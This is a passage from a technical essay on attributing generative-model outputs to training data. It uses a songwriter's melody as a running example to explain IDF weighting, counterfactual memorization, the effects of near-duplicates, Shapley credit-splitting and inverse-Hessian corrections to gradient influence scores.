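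OLMoTrace finds far more matches between a response and the training data than a reader could use, so it keeps only about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It picks those with the lowest span unigram probability, which is the product of the tokens' frequencies in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus have a product of 10⁻¹⁰. Three tokens that each make up 0.001% have a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter match ranks higher. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest matches, but this turned up documents that were less relevant to the response.

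The product of the individual word frequencies in a phrase would equal the phrase's real frequency only if writers chose each word independently. A long idiom has a very low product even if thousands of people use it. A filter that keeps matches with low products therefore tends to keep long matches with unusual words, which are not always distinctive.

OLMoTrace retrieves at most ten snippets for each match and picks them at random if there are more, so a passage with ten results could occur ten times in the corpus or a million times. It then sorts the retrieved documents by BM25, but calculates the IDF weights from those documents alone, so a name that is rare in the corpus gets little weight if it appears in all of them.

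These choices suit OLMoTrace's purpose of helping users explore, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output. To check whether a phrase is distinctive, a user can find it with OLMoTrace and then count its occurrences in the training corpus with infini-gram.

### How much ordinary output matches the web

Chatbots often write long passages that exactly match text on the web. For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial. Since they didn't have the training data, they searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. On average, 8–15% of the models' text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text.

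They compared this with short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. For all three kinds of writing, the median human text had no 50-character match. For the models, the median share of text in such matches was as high as 7.5%. People writing on the same subjects need the same stock phrases, so the difference suggests that the models repeat more than stock phrases.

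Another comparison supports this. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that were in their training data as for later ones. The models could use common journalistic phrases in either case, but could draw on memorised reports only for the earlier events.

An individual match is harder to judge. Some of the 50-character strings, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", appeared on only a handful of web pages. Others, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", were generic. Aerni and colleagues conclude that the line between common phrasing and problematic copying is fuzzy and subjective.

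Requiring longer matches removes most of the stock phrases. Nearly every generated text had a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% had one of 100 characters and about 0.01% had one of 1,000. Length isn't a perfect guide, however, because several of the longest matches were computer code, where programmers often write the same standard lines.

### Weighted melodies and court decisions

Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) applied IDF to melodies to see whether it helps predict how courts decide plagiarism cases. They took 20 cases from 1970 to 2005, including the dispute over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", and cut the melodies into patterns of one to four intervals. Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) report in *Singing from the same sheet* that the weights for this kind of measure come from a database of 14,000 pop songs.

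"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", for example, contains nine different patterns of two intervals, whose weights add up to 5.26. The opening pattern, a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones, has a weight of 1.57. A repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones has a weight of only 0.16.

Suppose one new song shares with "Twinkle" the two patterns around the leap (weights 1.57 and 1.36), and another shares three ordinary patterns (0.16, 0.19 and 0.22). The second song is closer to "Twinkle" by a plain count, since it shares three of the nine patterns and the first shares two. By weight, the first song shares 56% of the tune's total and the second 11%.

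This weighted share is one of several measures that Pendzich and Müllensiefen based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of similarity. It divides the weight of the shared patterns by the weight of all the patterns in the plaintiff's melody, so new material in the defendant's song doesn't lower the score. Müllensiefen and Cason report that Tversky's model came closer to the courts' decisions than the other methods, and that the version centred on the plaintiff's melody did best.

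Twenty cases are too few to establish much, though. The decisions split 7 to 13, so a rule that always predicted the more common outcome would be right 65% of the time. The researchers also measured accuracy at the cut-off score that worked best on these same cases, which makes a method look more accurate than it would be on new cases.

A larger study gives mixed support for weighting by rarity. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, collected 108 cases and built a vocabulary of melodic "words" from more than 18,000 Dutch melodies. On 39 cases that earlier researchers had also used, their best method had a 79% chance of scoring a random infringement case higher than a random non-infringement case, compared with 73% for the earlier method. Combining rarity with a Tversky measure improved the results, but plain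 IDF weights tended to make them worse. Park and colleagues chose the best of many settings after seeing the results, so 79% is probably optimistic.

Court decisions are an indirect test because judges also consider lyrics, arrangement and whether the defendant had access to the earlier song. A defendant can therefore win even if the shared melody is rare. Melodies whose history of borrowing is known would be better evidence.

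### Searching recordings by sound

Counting intervals requires a transcription, but most music models train on recordings. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) searched the recordings directly. They cut songs from the training data of VampNet, a music model, into 5 million three-second clips. They then ranked the clips by embedding similarity, using embeddings from two neural networks, CLAP and CLMR.

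As a check on the rankings, listeners heard a clip and chose which of two others sounded more like it. When one came from the highest-scoring group and the other from a lower group, listeners chose the higher-scoring clip 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. The test used only 15 starting clips, and some comparisons were easy because the lower-scoring clip was random.

The search also tolerates some changes to the music. It usually found the original after a pitch shift of up to three semitones or a speed change of up to 5%. It missed many originals after an octave shift or a speed change of more than 10%, although people easily recognise a song after either.

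Barnett and colleagues then had VampNet generate 10,000 clips. For 32% of these, the training data contained a clip with a CLMR similarity of at least 0.875, the range in which listeners had found clips most alike. They inferred that small sets of songs had strongly influenced at least 30% of the outputs.

That inference relies on the assumption that similarity shows influence, and another of their figures is a reason for caution. Random clips from the training data had an average CLMR similarity of 0.872 to their fifth-closest neighbour. A score of 0.875 is therefore about normal between a clip and several others in the collection, although some of those neighbours could be from the same track.

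A better sign of a distinctive match is a gap between the best match and the rest. If the songwriter's track scored 0.95 and no other track scored above 0.80, hers would deserve a closer look. But if 200 unrelated tracks scored between 0.93 and 0.95, the shared sound would probably be typical of the genre. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the melody was responsible, because the score reflects the overall sound, including instruments and drums.

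### How many matches to expect by chance

A rare melody can still turn up twice by coincidence. Frieler and Müllensiefen cite a 2011 study by Frieler and Riedemann in which people without musical training quickly made up melodies over a backing track. Frieler and Müllensiefen suggest that the law could treat writing melodies as a craft, though they recognise that this would in effect abolish German copyright law's special protection of melodies. A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how often two people will write the same melody, which we can't infer from how easy melodies are to write.

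Assume that each interval in the disputed melody has a probability of 0.2 at any point in any song, whatever came before it. A melody of 12 notes has 11 intervals, so the chance that it starts at a given point is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million. A catalogue of a million tracks with 200 melody notes each has 200 million starting points, so we should expect about four matches by chance. For 16 notes, the chance is 0.2¹⁵ and the expected number of matches is below 0.01, which seems to rule out coincidence for the songwriter's tune.

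The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, however. Each row of this table changes one part of the 16-note calculation.

| Assumption | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|
| 16 notes, probability 0.2 per interval | 0.007 |
| Probability 0.3 per interval | 2.9 |
| Any one note may differ by up to five semitones | 1.1 |
| A match for any of 300 passages in the generated song | 2.0 |
| The tune is an eight-note phrase sung twice, and one passage in ten repeats in this way | 256 |

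The weakest assumption is independence, meaning that an interval's probability doesn't depend on the intervals before it. Real melodies follow scales and chords, tend to turn back after a large leap, and repeat themselves. In the last row, repetition makes the other eight notes almost certain to match once the first eight do. Requiring the same note lengths, however, can make a chance match much less likely.

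Choruses and cover versions also mean that the 200 million starting points are not independent. This doesn't change the expected number of matches, but it makes them cluster. A single coincidence could show up as eight matches in one song and another eight in each of its covers.

The fourth row of the table covers how the search began. If the songwriter recognised one tune, the calculation for one passage is the right starting point. If a company compared every passage of the generated song with the catalogue and reported the best match, there were 300 chances for a coincidental match.

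An empirical baseline avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst can take several thousand 16-note passages from other songs in the catalogue and count how many tracks by unrelated writers contain each one. These counts already reflect the effects of scales, habits and repetition. Some matches will come from unnoticed copying, so the baseline will somewhat overestimate how often passages match by chance, which makes false accusations less likely.

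### Copies and independent sources

Copies cause a more serious error. If the songwriter's track were reposted a thousand times, her melody would occur in 1,003 of the million tracks. Its IDF weight would drop from 5.5 to 3.0, not far above the loop's 2.3, although the melody would be as distinctive as before. A lyric that appears on 1,000 websites has the same problem.

In the human-written film reviews that Aerni and colleagues collected, an average of more than 7% of the text matched the web, although the median was zero. The researchers looked up the source of the longest match in each of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other websites. Counting those 122 reviews as separate uses of a phrase would have made one person's words look like a common expression.

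Before using a count as evidence, the analyst therefore has to date the matches, trace where they came from and group them by source. A match that predates the songwriter's track can't be a copy of it. The analyst has to date the work itself, because a web page or an upload can be decades newer than the song it contains. For later matches, the surrounding material can help show whether they were copied. If two pages share a sentence and the paragraphs on either side, one is probably a copy of the other or both have the same source. If they share only the sentence, they are more likely to be independent. In music, writing credits and lyrics can identify cover versions.

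Grouping reduces the songwriter's three matches to one source, and it would do the same to a thousand reposts. The loop's 5,000 tracks might shrink to 4,000 sources, so the loop would still be common. The grouping will never be perfect, because even a stock phrase had a first user and most people learned it from somebody else. The analyst can show only that no known chain of copying connects two works.

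A classification of memorised text makes it easier to see what a count leaves out. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which a language model can reproduce a training passage:

- **Recitation** is the reproduction of a passage that occurs many times in the training data.
- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a predictable template, such as boilerplate.
- **Recollection** is the reproduction of any other passage, one that the model saw only rarely.

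Reconstruction fits common building blocks best, since the model could fill in the pattern without having seen that exact passage. Recollection is the strongest sign of distinctive content. Recitation could indicate either, because it covers both a lyric reposted 1,000 times and an idiom that 1,000 people used independently, and only the history of the copies can distinguish the two.

The same difficulty affects a proposal to use the model itself to judge what is generic. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) argues that the biases a generative model picks up from its data could indicate how generic an expression is, and so how much protection it deserves. Copyright offices could use such assessments when deciding whether to register a work, and owners could use them when negotiating licences. The argument holds only if the data reflect the actual state of the culture.

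A corpus full of reposts doesn't meet that condition. A model trained on 1,000 copies of one lyric will predict it easily, just as it would a real cliché. The model's predictions would be more informative if its training data had excluded the lyric and all its copies, because it could then predict the words only from other writers' work.

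## Testing dependence by leaving works out of training

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model predicts a text when it has trained on that text. Vitaly Feldman defined it for classifiers in 2020 in terms of leave-one-out retraining, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted it to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They wanted to screen out the familiar phrases and templates that most other memorization tests turned up, without using hand-made rules.

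The measure is a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here x is a training document, S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is an average over random subsets and the randomness of training. If models trained on a document correctly predict 60% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 35%, the document's score is 0.25.

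Attribution needs the effect of one text on another. Counterfactual influence measures this by testing the same models on a different text, x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

In the songwriter's case, x would be her track and x′ would be the generated song. Counterfactual memorization is the special case where x and x′ are the same text, so researchers also call it self-influence.

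Zhang and colleagues avoided retraining for every document by training a fixed set of models, each on its own random subset of the data. To test a document, they split the models into those that had trained on it and those that hadn't, and took the difference between the two groups' average accuracy. They split the same models differently for the next document.

### Two million documents and 400 models

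Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents each from RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web text) and English Wikipedia. For each dataset, they trained 400 small models, each on a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. Training the 400 models took about as much computation as 100 training runs on all the documents.

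Templated text scored low, as hoped. Two RealNews articles about stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, both scored about 0.036, while a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Among documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. This is a moderate relationship, accounting for about 15% of the variation in scores. It covers only about 38,000 of the two million news articles, because the rest had no near-duplicates.

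Text that looked odd got the highest scores. A news item entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a soup recipe and a page that mixed English with Arabic both scored 0.58. Websites with television listings or car adverts also scored high. A model predicts such text poorly unless it has trained on it, even if the content is mundane. A high score therefore doesn't prove creative distinctiveness, and a song could score high because of an unusual file format or a badly recorded drum track.

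A low score is ambiguous too. Some documents scored low because the models couldn't predict them well even after training on them. The analyst can identify these documents by looking at the two average accuracies separately, since both are high for common text and low for unlearnable text.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of each training document on validation texts, which no model had trained on. Most of these texts received almost no influence from any single document. In the strongest example they print, with an influence of 0.38, the training document and the validation text were the same article at two versions of one web address. The next strongest were an Associated Press report published on two websites (0.12) and two accounts of one ice hockey game in slightly different words (0.07). When many training documents followed the same template as the validation text,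 they split the influence and each had little.

The researchers repeated this for 24,576 texts generated by Grover, a larger language model, and the strongest influences were about half as large. This result is weaker evidence about attribution because they measured how well their own small models predicted Grover's texts instead of retraining Grover, which had also learned from news articles outside their two million. All the models in the experiment also went through their data 60 times, far more than large language models usually do, and memorization grows with each pass.

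### What a counting model shows about copies

A model that only counts makes the effect of copies easy to calculate. It gives a continuation the probability

p = (n + 0.001) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of times the preceding words occurred in training and n is the number of times this continuation followed them. With no data at all, the probability is 0.001. Assume that the preceding words always had the same continuation, so n and N are equal.

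If the model saw the continuation once, p is 0.5005. Removing its source lowers p to 0.001, and the natural logarithm of p falls by 6.2. If the model saw it 1,000 times, removing one copy lowers p from 0.999002 to 0.999001, and the logarithm falls by about 0.000001. Removing all 1,000 copies lowers the logarithm by 6.9.

Removing any one copy leaves 999 others, so the effects of removing each copy alone add up to only 0.001. If the analyst removed the copies one after another, the first 999 removals would lower the logarithm by 0.7 in total, and the last would lower it by 6.2.

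These numbers are the same for a stock phrase that 1,000 writers used independently and a lyric that 1,000 websites copied from one song, whether the analyst removes one occurrence or all of them. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to trace the copies, group them by source, and then remove one source at a time. The table gives the fall in log probability for the lyric, the phrase, and the songwriter's melody, which is in her track and two covers.

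| What the analyst removes | Melody in three tracks | Lyric copied 1,000 times | Phrase in 1,000 independent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work | 0.12 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| All works from one source | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.000001 |
| All works with the passage | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Only the middle row distinguishes the lyric from the phrase. The top row would also mislead the songwriter about her melody, because the covers hide most of her track's effect.

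A score from small random subsets can also greatly overstate how much the full model depends on one track. If each subset contains 25% of the catalogue, both covers are missing from 56% of subsets, which leaves the songwriter's track as the only possible source of the melody. The track's average effect across all subsets is 3.6, about thirty times its effect of 0.12 on a model trained on the full catalogue.

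Unlike the counting model, real networks can sometimes reconstruct a formulaic phrase from similar ones. In those cases, removing every occurrence of the phrase from training would cause a smaller fall than 6.9, which would be evidence that the phrase is generic.

### When near-duplicates hide memorization

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how near-duplicates affect a real language model. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and a collection of questions with reference answers. They included 1,000 records once each. For another 100 records, they included the original and four altered versions, each with one random token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned the model 1,000 separate times, each time on a random half of the resulting 1,500 records.

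Finally, they measured how much each record lowered the loss on itself and on every other record. To see how well the model had memorized an answer, they gave it the question and scored its reply against the reference answer using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
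| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of records without them, but the model reproduced their answers much more closely. For example, it repeated most of a passage about how the Chilean sea bass got its name, though it credited the wrong person with inventing the name. Someone who looked only at self-influence would have concluded that the model had memorized these records less. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites an even stronger effect from exact repetition. Models generated a sequence seen ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one seen once.

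The ratio in the last row is more helpful. When it is close to 1, at least two training examples have nearly the same effect on the text, which suggests near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues also tried the ratio on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, without planting any duplicates. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

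However, the ratio can't show who copied whom, so two independent uses of the same phrase could look like an original and a copy. If a phrase had thousands of uses, the influence of each would be so close to zero that the ratio would mostly reflect noise. The language experiment also used a tiny training set, in which each record mattered far more than it would in pretraining.

Copies don't have to be close to have this effect. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted made-up sequences of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned another 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. They used the model's loss to tell the inserted sequences from similar new ones. The table shows how often this test ranked an inserted sequence as more likely to have been in the training data than a new one. Guessing would give 0.50.

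| Versions of each sequence in the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.68 |

Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences that occur more than once in the Pile, a widely used training corpus, also had a version with at most four tokens changed. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with 10% of their content changed keep 60–80% of the effect of exact copies. A source group therefore has to include edited reposts, misheard lyrics and loose covers.

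### How wide the removal should be

Incomplete removal can make a model look independent of a source it depends on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of a training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. One model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did this for 151,598 sequences.

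The researchers deleted all the completed sequences from the training data and trained new models. When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. They searched the original training data for a random selection of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

They also tried a much wider filter, which deleted any 50-token window that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The model trained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of the sequences. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the continuation. These completions show how a real network can behave after something generic is removed from its training data.

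A filter this wide removes too much for attribution. Applied to a stock phrase, it would delete passages by many unrelated writers, and a drop in the phrase's probability would show only that the model had learned it from some of them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that tests of whether a text was in the training data could treat a group of similar sequences as one unit. For attribution, similarity is a good way to find candidates for the group, but the analyst should keep only works that share a source.

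*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a text as held out from the comparison model only if that model's training data contains no near-duplicates of it. Models built for other purposes rarely meet this condition.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Retraining it was too expensive, so they compared it with a checkpoint from before a late stage of training. They prompted both versions with the openings of Python functions from that stage. The later version reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, and the earlier one reproduced 1.2%. The comparison doesn't show whether the earlier version reproduced functions because it had been trained on nearly identical code or because they were boilerplate.

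### Training randomness and the number of models

Training runs differ by chance because the parameters start at random values and the examples come in a random order. The effect of one track can easily be smaller than these differences. *TRAP* (2026) points out that comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the example's counterfactual effect. Because the estimate is unbiased, its errors would average out over many such pairs.

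The number of models needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the log probability of the melody varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If n models train with the track and n without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/n). To make the effect at least twice the standard error, the analyst would need:

- one model of each kind for an effect of 6.6 (the track and both covers)
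- six of each kind for an effect of 0.12 (the track alone)
- about 80 billion of each kind for an effect of 0.000001 (one work out of 1,000)

Given the last figure, the analyst cannot measure the effect of a single use of a common phrase, but can still show that it is smaller than some limit, which is normally enough.

Zhang and colleagues checked how many models they needed to rank documents by memorization. Rankings from separate sets agreed closely once each set had 96 models. The ranking from 192 models correlated at 0.99 or higher with the ranking from all 400, but the 400 included those 192, which raises the correlation. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues found that self-influence scores barely varied between sets of 500 models. Both checks concern a record's effect on itself, which is usually its largest effect. A track's effect on a generated song is likely to be smaller and to take more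 models to measure.

Measurements of a training sequence's effect are less noisy when the models trained with and without it share the same starting values and data order. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method based on compressed gradients, used this pairing to measure the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one small model on the full set and one without each sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Even after averaging over the seeds, LoRIF's predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra, another attribution method.

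Removing groups gave much clearer results. In a second test, the researchers removed the 128 blocks of text, out of 232,585, that LoRIF scored highest for a given query. The query's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token, rose by 0.87 on average, with only three runs for each removal. Larger removals need a full deletion test, because deleting data can also shorten training.

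Noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Researchers often grade a method by retraining on many random subsets of the training data and correlating its predictions with the results. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that the ratio of variance from training randomness to variance from the choice of subset was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for a model that matches questions with answers.

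If this ratio is λ and each subset gets R training runs, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). With one run per subset, a perfect method would score only 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Five runs per subset, a common choice, would raise the image result to 0.77. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. A low reported correlation with retraining is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the researchers averaged and whether they corrected for noise.

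### Looking at the whole distribution of models

Averages also hide how the effect varies between runs. Removing the songwriter's track might lower the log probability of her melody by 0.6 in every run, or by 6 in one run in ten and not at all in the others. The average effect is 0.6 in both cases, but in the second, most models would have been just as likely to produce the melody without her track.

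Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and to ask how removing an example changes that distribution. They suggest three measures:

- **Mean influence** is the change in the average result, which is what counterfactual influence estimates.
- **Variance influence** is the change in how much the results vary between runs.
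- **Wasserstein influence** is based on how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the shape.

In a small experiment, networks were trained to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so that neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence. Comparing only the averages would have understated its influence.

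Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend leave-one-out retraining against the criticism that influence functions can't predict its results. They argue that the comparison is noisy but still valid, because removing one example changes the distribution only slightly and it takes many runs to see the change. They prove that influence functions can approximate the new distribution without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, though the proof still assumes long enough training and a well-behaved loss.

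Counterfactual influence describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but a dispute about one released model concerns the result of a single run. If leaving out the source group has a similar effect in every run, the average effect is good evidence about the released model. If the effect varies a lot, the best evidence would come from repeating the original run without the source group, using the same starting values and data order, provided the company recorded them.

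### Removing a source and sharing the credit

Group removal tests whether the model would have produced the passage without a given source. A company dividing a payment among rights holders must instead decide how much of the result to credit to each.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide a joint result. A work's Shapley value is the average change in the log probability of the passage when that work is added to the training data, taken over all possible orders of adding the works one at a time. The shares always add up to the joint effect of all the works.

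In the counting model, the first of the three tracks with the songwriter's melody contributes 6.2, the second 0.29 and the third 0.12. Each track is equally likely to come first, so each gets a third of the total, or 2.2. The covers therefore receive two thirds of the credit for her melody. If someone else reposted her track seven times, her share would drop to 0.7 and the reposts would get 4.8 in total.

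Grouping by source solves this problem. If the three tracks and all the reposts count as one contributor, that contributor gets credit for the whole effect. Contracts and copyright law then determine how the songwriter and the cover artists split the money.

When a stock phrase appears in 1,000 independent works, leaving out one source and computing Shapley values give different results, even after grouping. Removing any one source lowers the phrase's log probability by 0.000001, so the model doesn't depend on any single one. Each source's Shapley value is 0.0069, nearly 7,000 times as much, because the values must add up to the total gain of 6.9. A writer can therefore get a positive Shapley value even if the model would have produced the same phrase without their work, so a positive value isn't evidence of borrowing.

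Shapley values are also much harder to compute. With just 20 sources there are more than a million combinations to train on, so in practice researchers have to sample some of them or approximate the results of retraining.

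## Correcting gradient scores for what many examples share

Retraining a large model takes too much compute for most analysts, so they rely on gradient scores. The simplest is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient. It can be large because the two gradients point the same way, or just because one of them is very long.

Long texts and recordings tend to get large scores because their gradients add up contributions from many tokens. A 2,000-token web page loosely related to the query can outscore a single sentence that matches it closely. Atypical examples also tend to get large scores because the model predicts them badly, which makes their gradients large. A recording of static could have a large score, positive or negative, for almost every song a model generates.

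Standard material distorts the ranking even when all gradients have the same length. If most of a generated song is standard, most of its gradient probably comes from standard features, and tracks full of those features will match it best. Chang and colleagues had this problem with factual queries that followed templates such as "[name] is located in the following country". Passages that resembled the template kept ranking high, regardless of which fact the query was about.

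### Unit normalization and relative influence

Unit normalization divides each gradient by its own length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, proposed a similar correction for influence functions. They looked for the training example that could change the query's loss the most while its effect on the whole model stayed within a fixed limit. The formula depends on how one measures that effect:

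- **θ-relative influence** limits how far the parameters move. It divides the influence score by the length of H⁻¹∇L(z).
- **ℓ-relative influence** limits how much the model's predictions change overall. It divides the score by √I(z, z), the square root of the example's influence on itself.

Barshan and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with ℓ-relative influence on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Across 10,000 test images, ordinary influence functions picked only 2,704 different training images as the most influential. These were mostly outliers that affected predictions in general, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. ℓ-relative influence picked 8,776 different images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.94.

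They then removed the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Removing the images picked by ordinary influence functions had a slightly larger effect on the test loss than removing those picked by relative influence (0.0106 against 0.0086), but it changed the losses across the training set about 13 times as much.

However, relative influence doesn't separate rare content from common content. In another test, a classifier had to assign the surname Vasyukov to a language. Ordinary influence functions returned Russian names that the classifier had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi. Relative influence returned Russian names ending in "kov". Those names are better explanations, but "kov" is a common building block of Russian surnames.

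Researchers still use the correction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies it with EK-FAC in a study of how language models learn grammar, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the results.

### A worked example with two directions

The inverse Hessian discounts common content more directly. The example model again has a curvature of 100 in the direction of the songwriter's loop and 1 in the direction of her melody. This time the generated song is mostly loop, with the gradient (10, 1). A common track with the loop but not the melody has the gradient (10, 0). A rare match, with the melody and a little of the loop, has the gradient (1, 1).

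| Score | Common track | Rare match |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 100 | 11 |
| Cosine | 0.995 | 0.774 |
| Inverse Hessian | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Inverse Hessian and cosine | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| θ-relative influence | 10 | 1.1 |

The cosine still ranks the common track first because the query's gradient points almost entirely along the loop's direction. The inverse Hessian divides the loop's part of each product by 100. The common track then scores 100/100 = 1.0 and the rare match scores 10/100 + 1 = 1.1, so the rare match ranks first.

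That lead would disappear if the common track were twice as long, with the gradient (20, 0). Its inverse-Hessian score would double to 2.0, and it would rank first again. The analyst can prevent this by combining the two corrections, multiplying both gradients by H^(−1/2) and then taking the cosine. The longer track then still scores 0.707.

The combination gives the same ranking as ℓ-relative influence. θ-relative influence ranks the common track first again, because it divides by the length of the parameter change, which the Hessian has made very small for that track. The two forms gave similar results on the handwritten digits, but they can disagree about stock material.

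The second moments that many optimizers already store during training can substitute for the Hessian, and using them takes less compute. A parameter's second moment is the average of its squared gradient. Dividing each entry of a gradient by the square root of the matching second moment shrinks the entries for parameters that have large gradients on most examples.

In the example, dividing by the second moments works as well as using the inverse Hessian if the loop and the melody each have their own parameter. If instead the loop raises two parameters equally, and the melody raises one and lowers the other, both second moments are 50.5, and dividing by them does not change the ranking. The full matrix can still separate the loop from the melody because it also includes how the two parameters vary together.

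### How far the inverse Hessian resembles inverse document frequency

In the catalogue used to illustrate inverse document frequency (IDF), the loop occurs in 5,000 of a million tracks and the melody in three. Assume that each has its own gradient direction, and that every track containing it has a component of 1 in that direction. The average squared component, which approximates the curvature, is 0.005 for the loop and 0.000003 for the melody.

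The inverses, 200 and 333,333, are the ratios inside the IDF formula. IDF takes their logarithms, 2.3 and 5.5, so it gives the melody about 2.4 times the loop's weight. The inverse Hessian gives the melody 1,667 times the loop's weight.

In practice, the small constant that analysts add to the Hessian's diagonal narrows the gap. With a constant of 0.001, the weights become 167 and 997. A melody that appears in 30 tracks would get 971, almost the same as a melody that appears in three. The corrected score then separates common elements from rare ones, but not rare ones from nearly unique ones.

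The resemblance has some theoretical support. In *Deriving TF-IDF as a Fisher Kernel*, Elkan (2005) used a probability model of documents to derive a way of comparing them, with components similar to term frequency and IDF. In his classification tests, the standard combination of term frequency and IDF still did best. However, IDF and the inverse Hessian have different justifications. In *Understanding inverse document frequency*, Robertson (2004) justifies IDF using the traditional probabilistic model of document retrieval, whereas the inverse Hessian comes from calculating how far the parameters would move.

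The comparison fails when gradients differ in size, because curvature doesn't count examples. Ten thousand tracks with a component of 1 produce the same curvature as one odd recording with a component of 100. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, use a measure that separates the two cases, called the participation ratio:

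Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is example i's contribution to the curvature in one direction, and n is the number of examples. In a catalogue of a million tracks, Ψ would be 0.01 for the ten thousand tracks and 0.000001 for the odd recording. Ψ is therefore more like document frequency than the curvature is.

Curvature also understates how common predictable material is. For a simple yes-or-no prediction, each example adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model predicts the loop with probability 0.999 and the melody with probability 0.5, the 5,000 loops add 5.0 in total and the three melodies add 0.75. The loop would still score low because its own gradient would be tiny, but its curvature would make it seem only about seven times as common as the melody.

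Real directions tend to blend many features, so an analyst can't look up the curvature of "the melody" the way they could look up a word. Reposts also lower the melody's weight, as they do with IDF.

### Memorized and shared structure in the weights

Weighting by inverse curvature helps only if distinctive material lies in directions of low curvature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that this is largely true of text a language model can recite.

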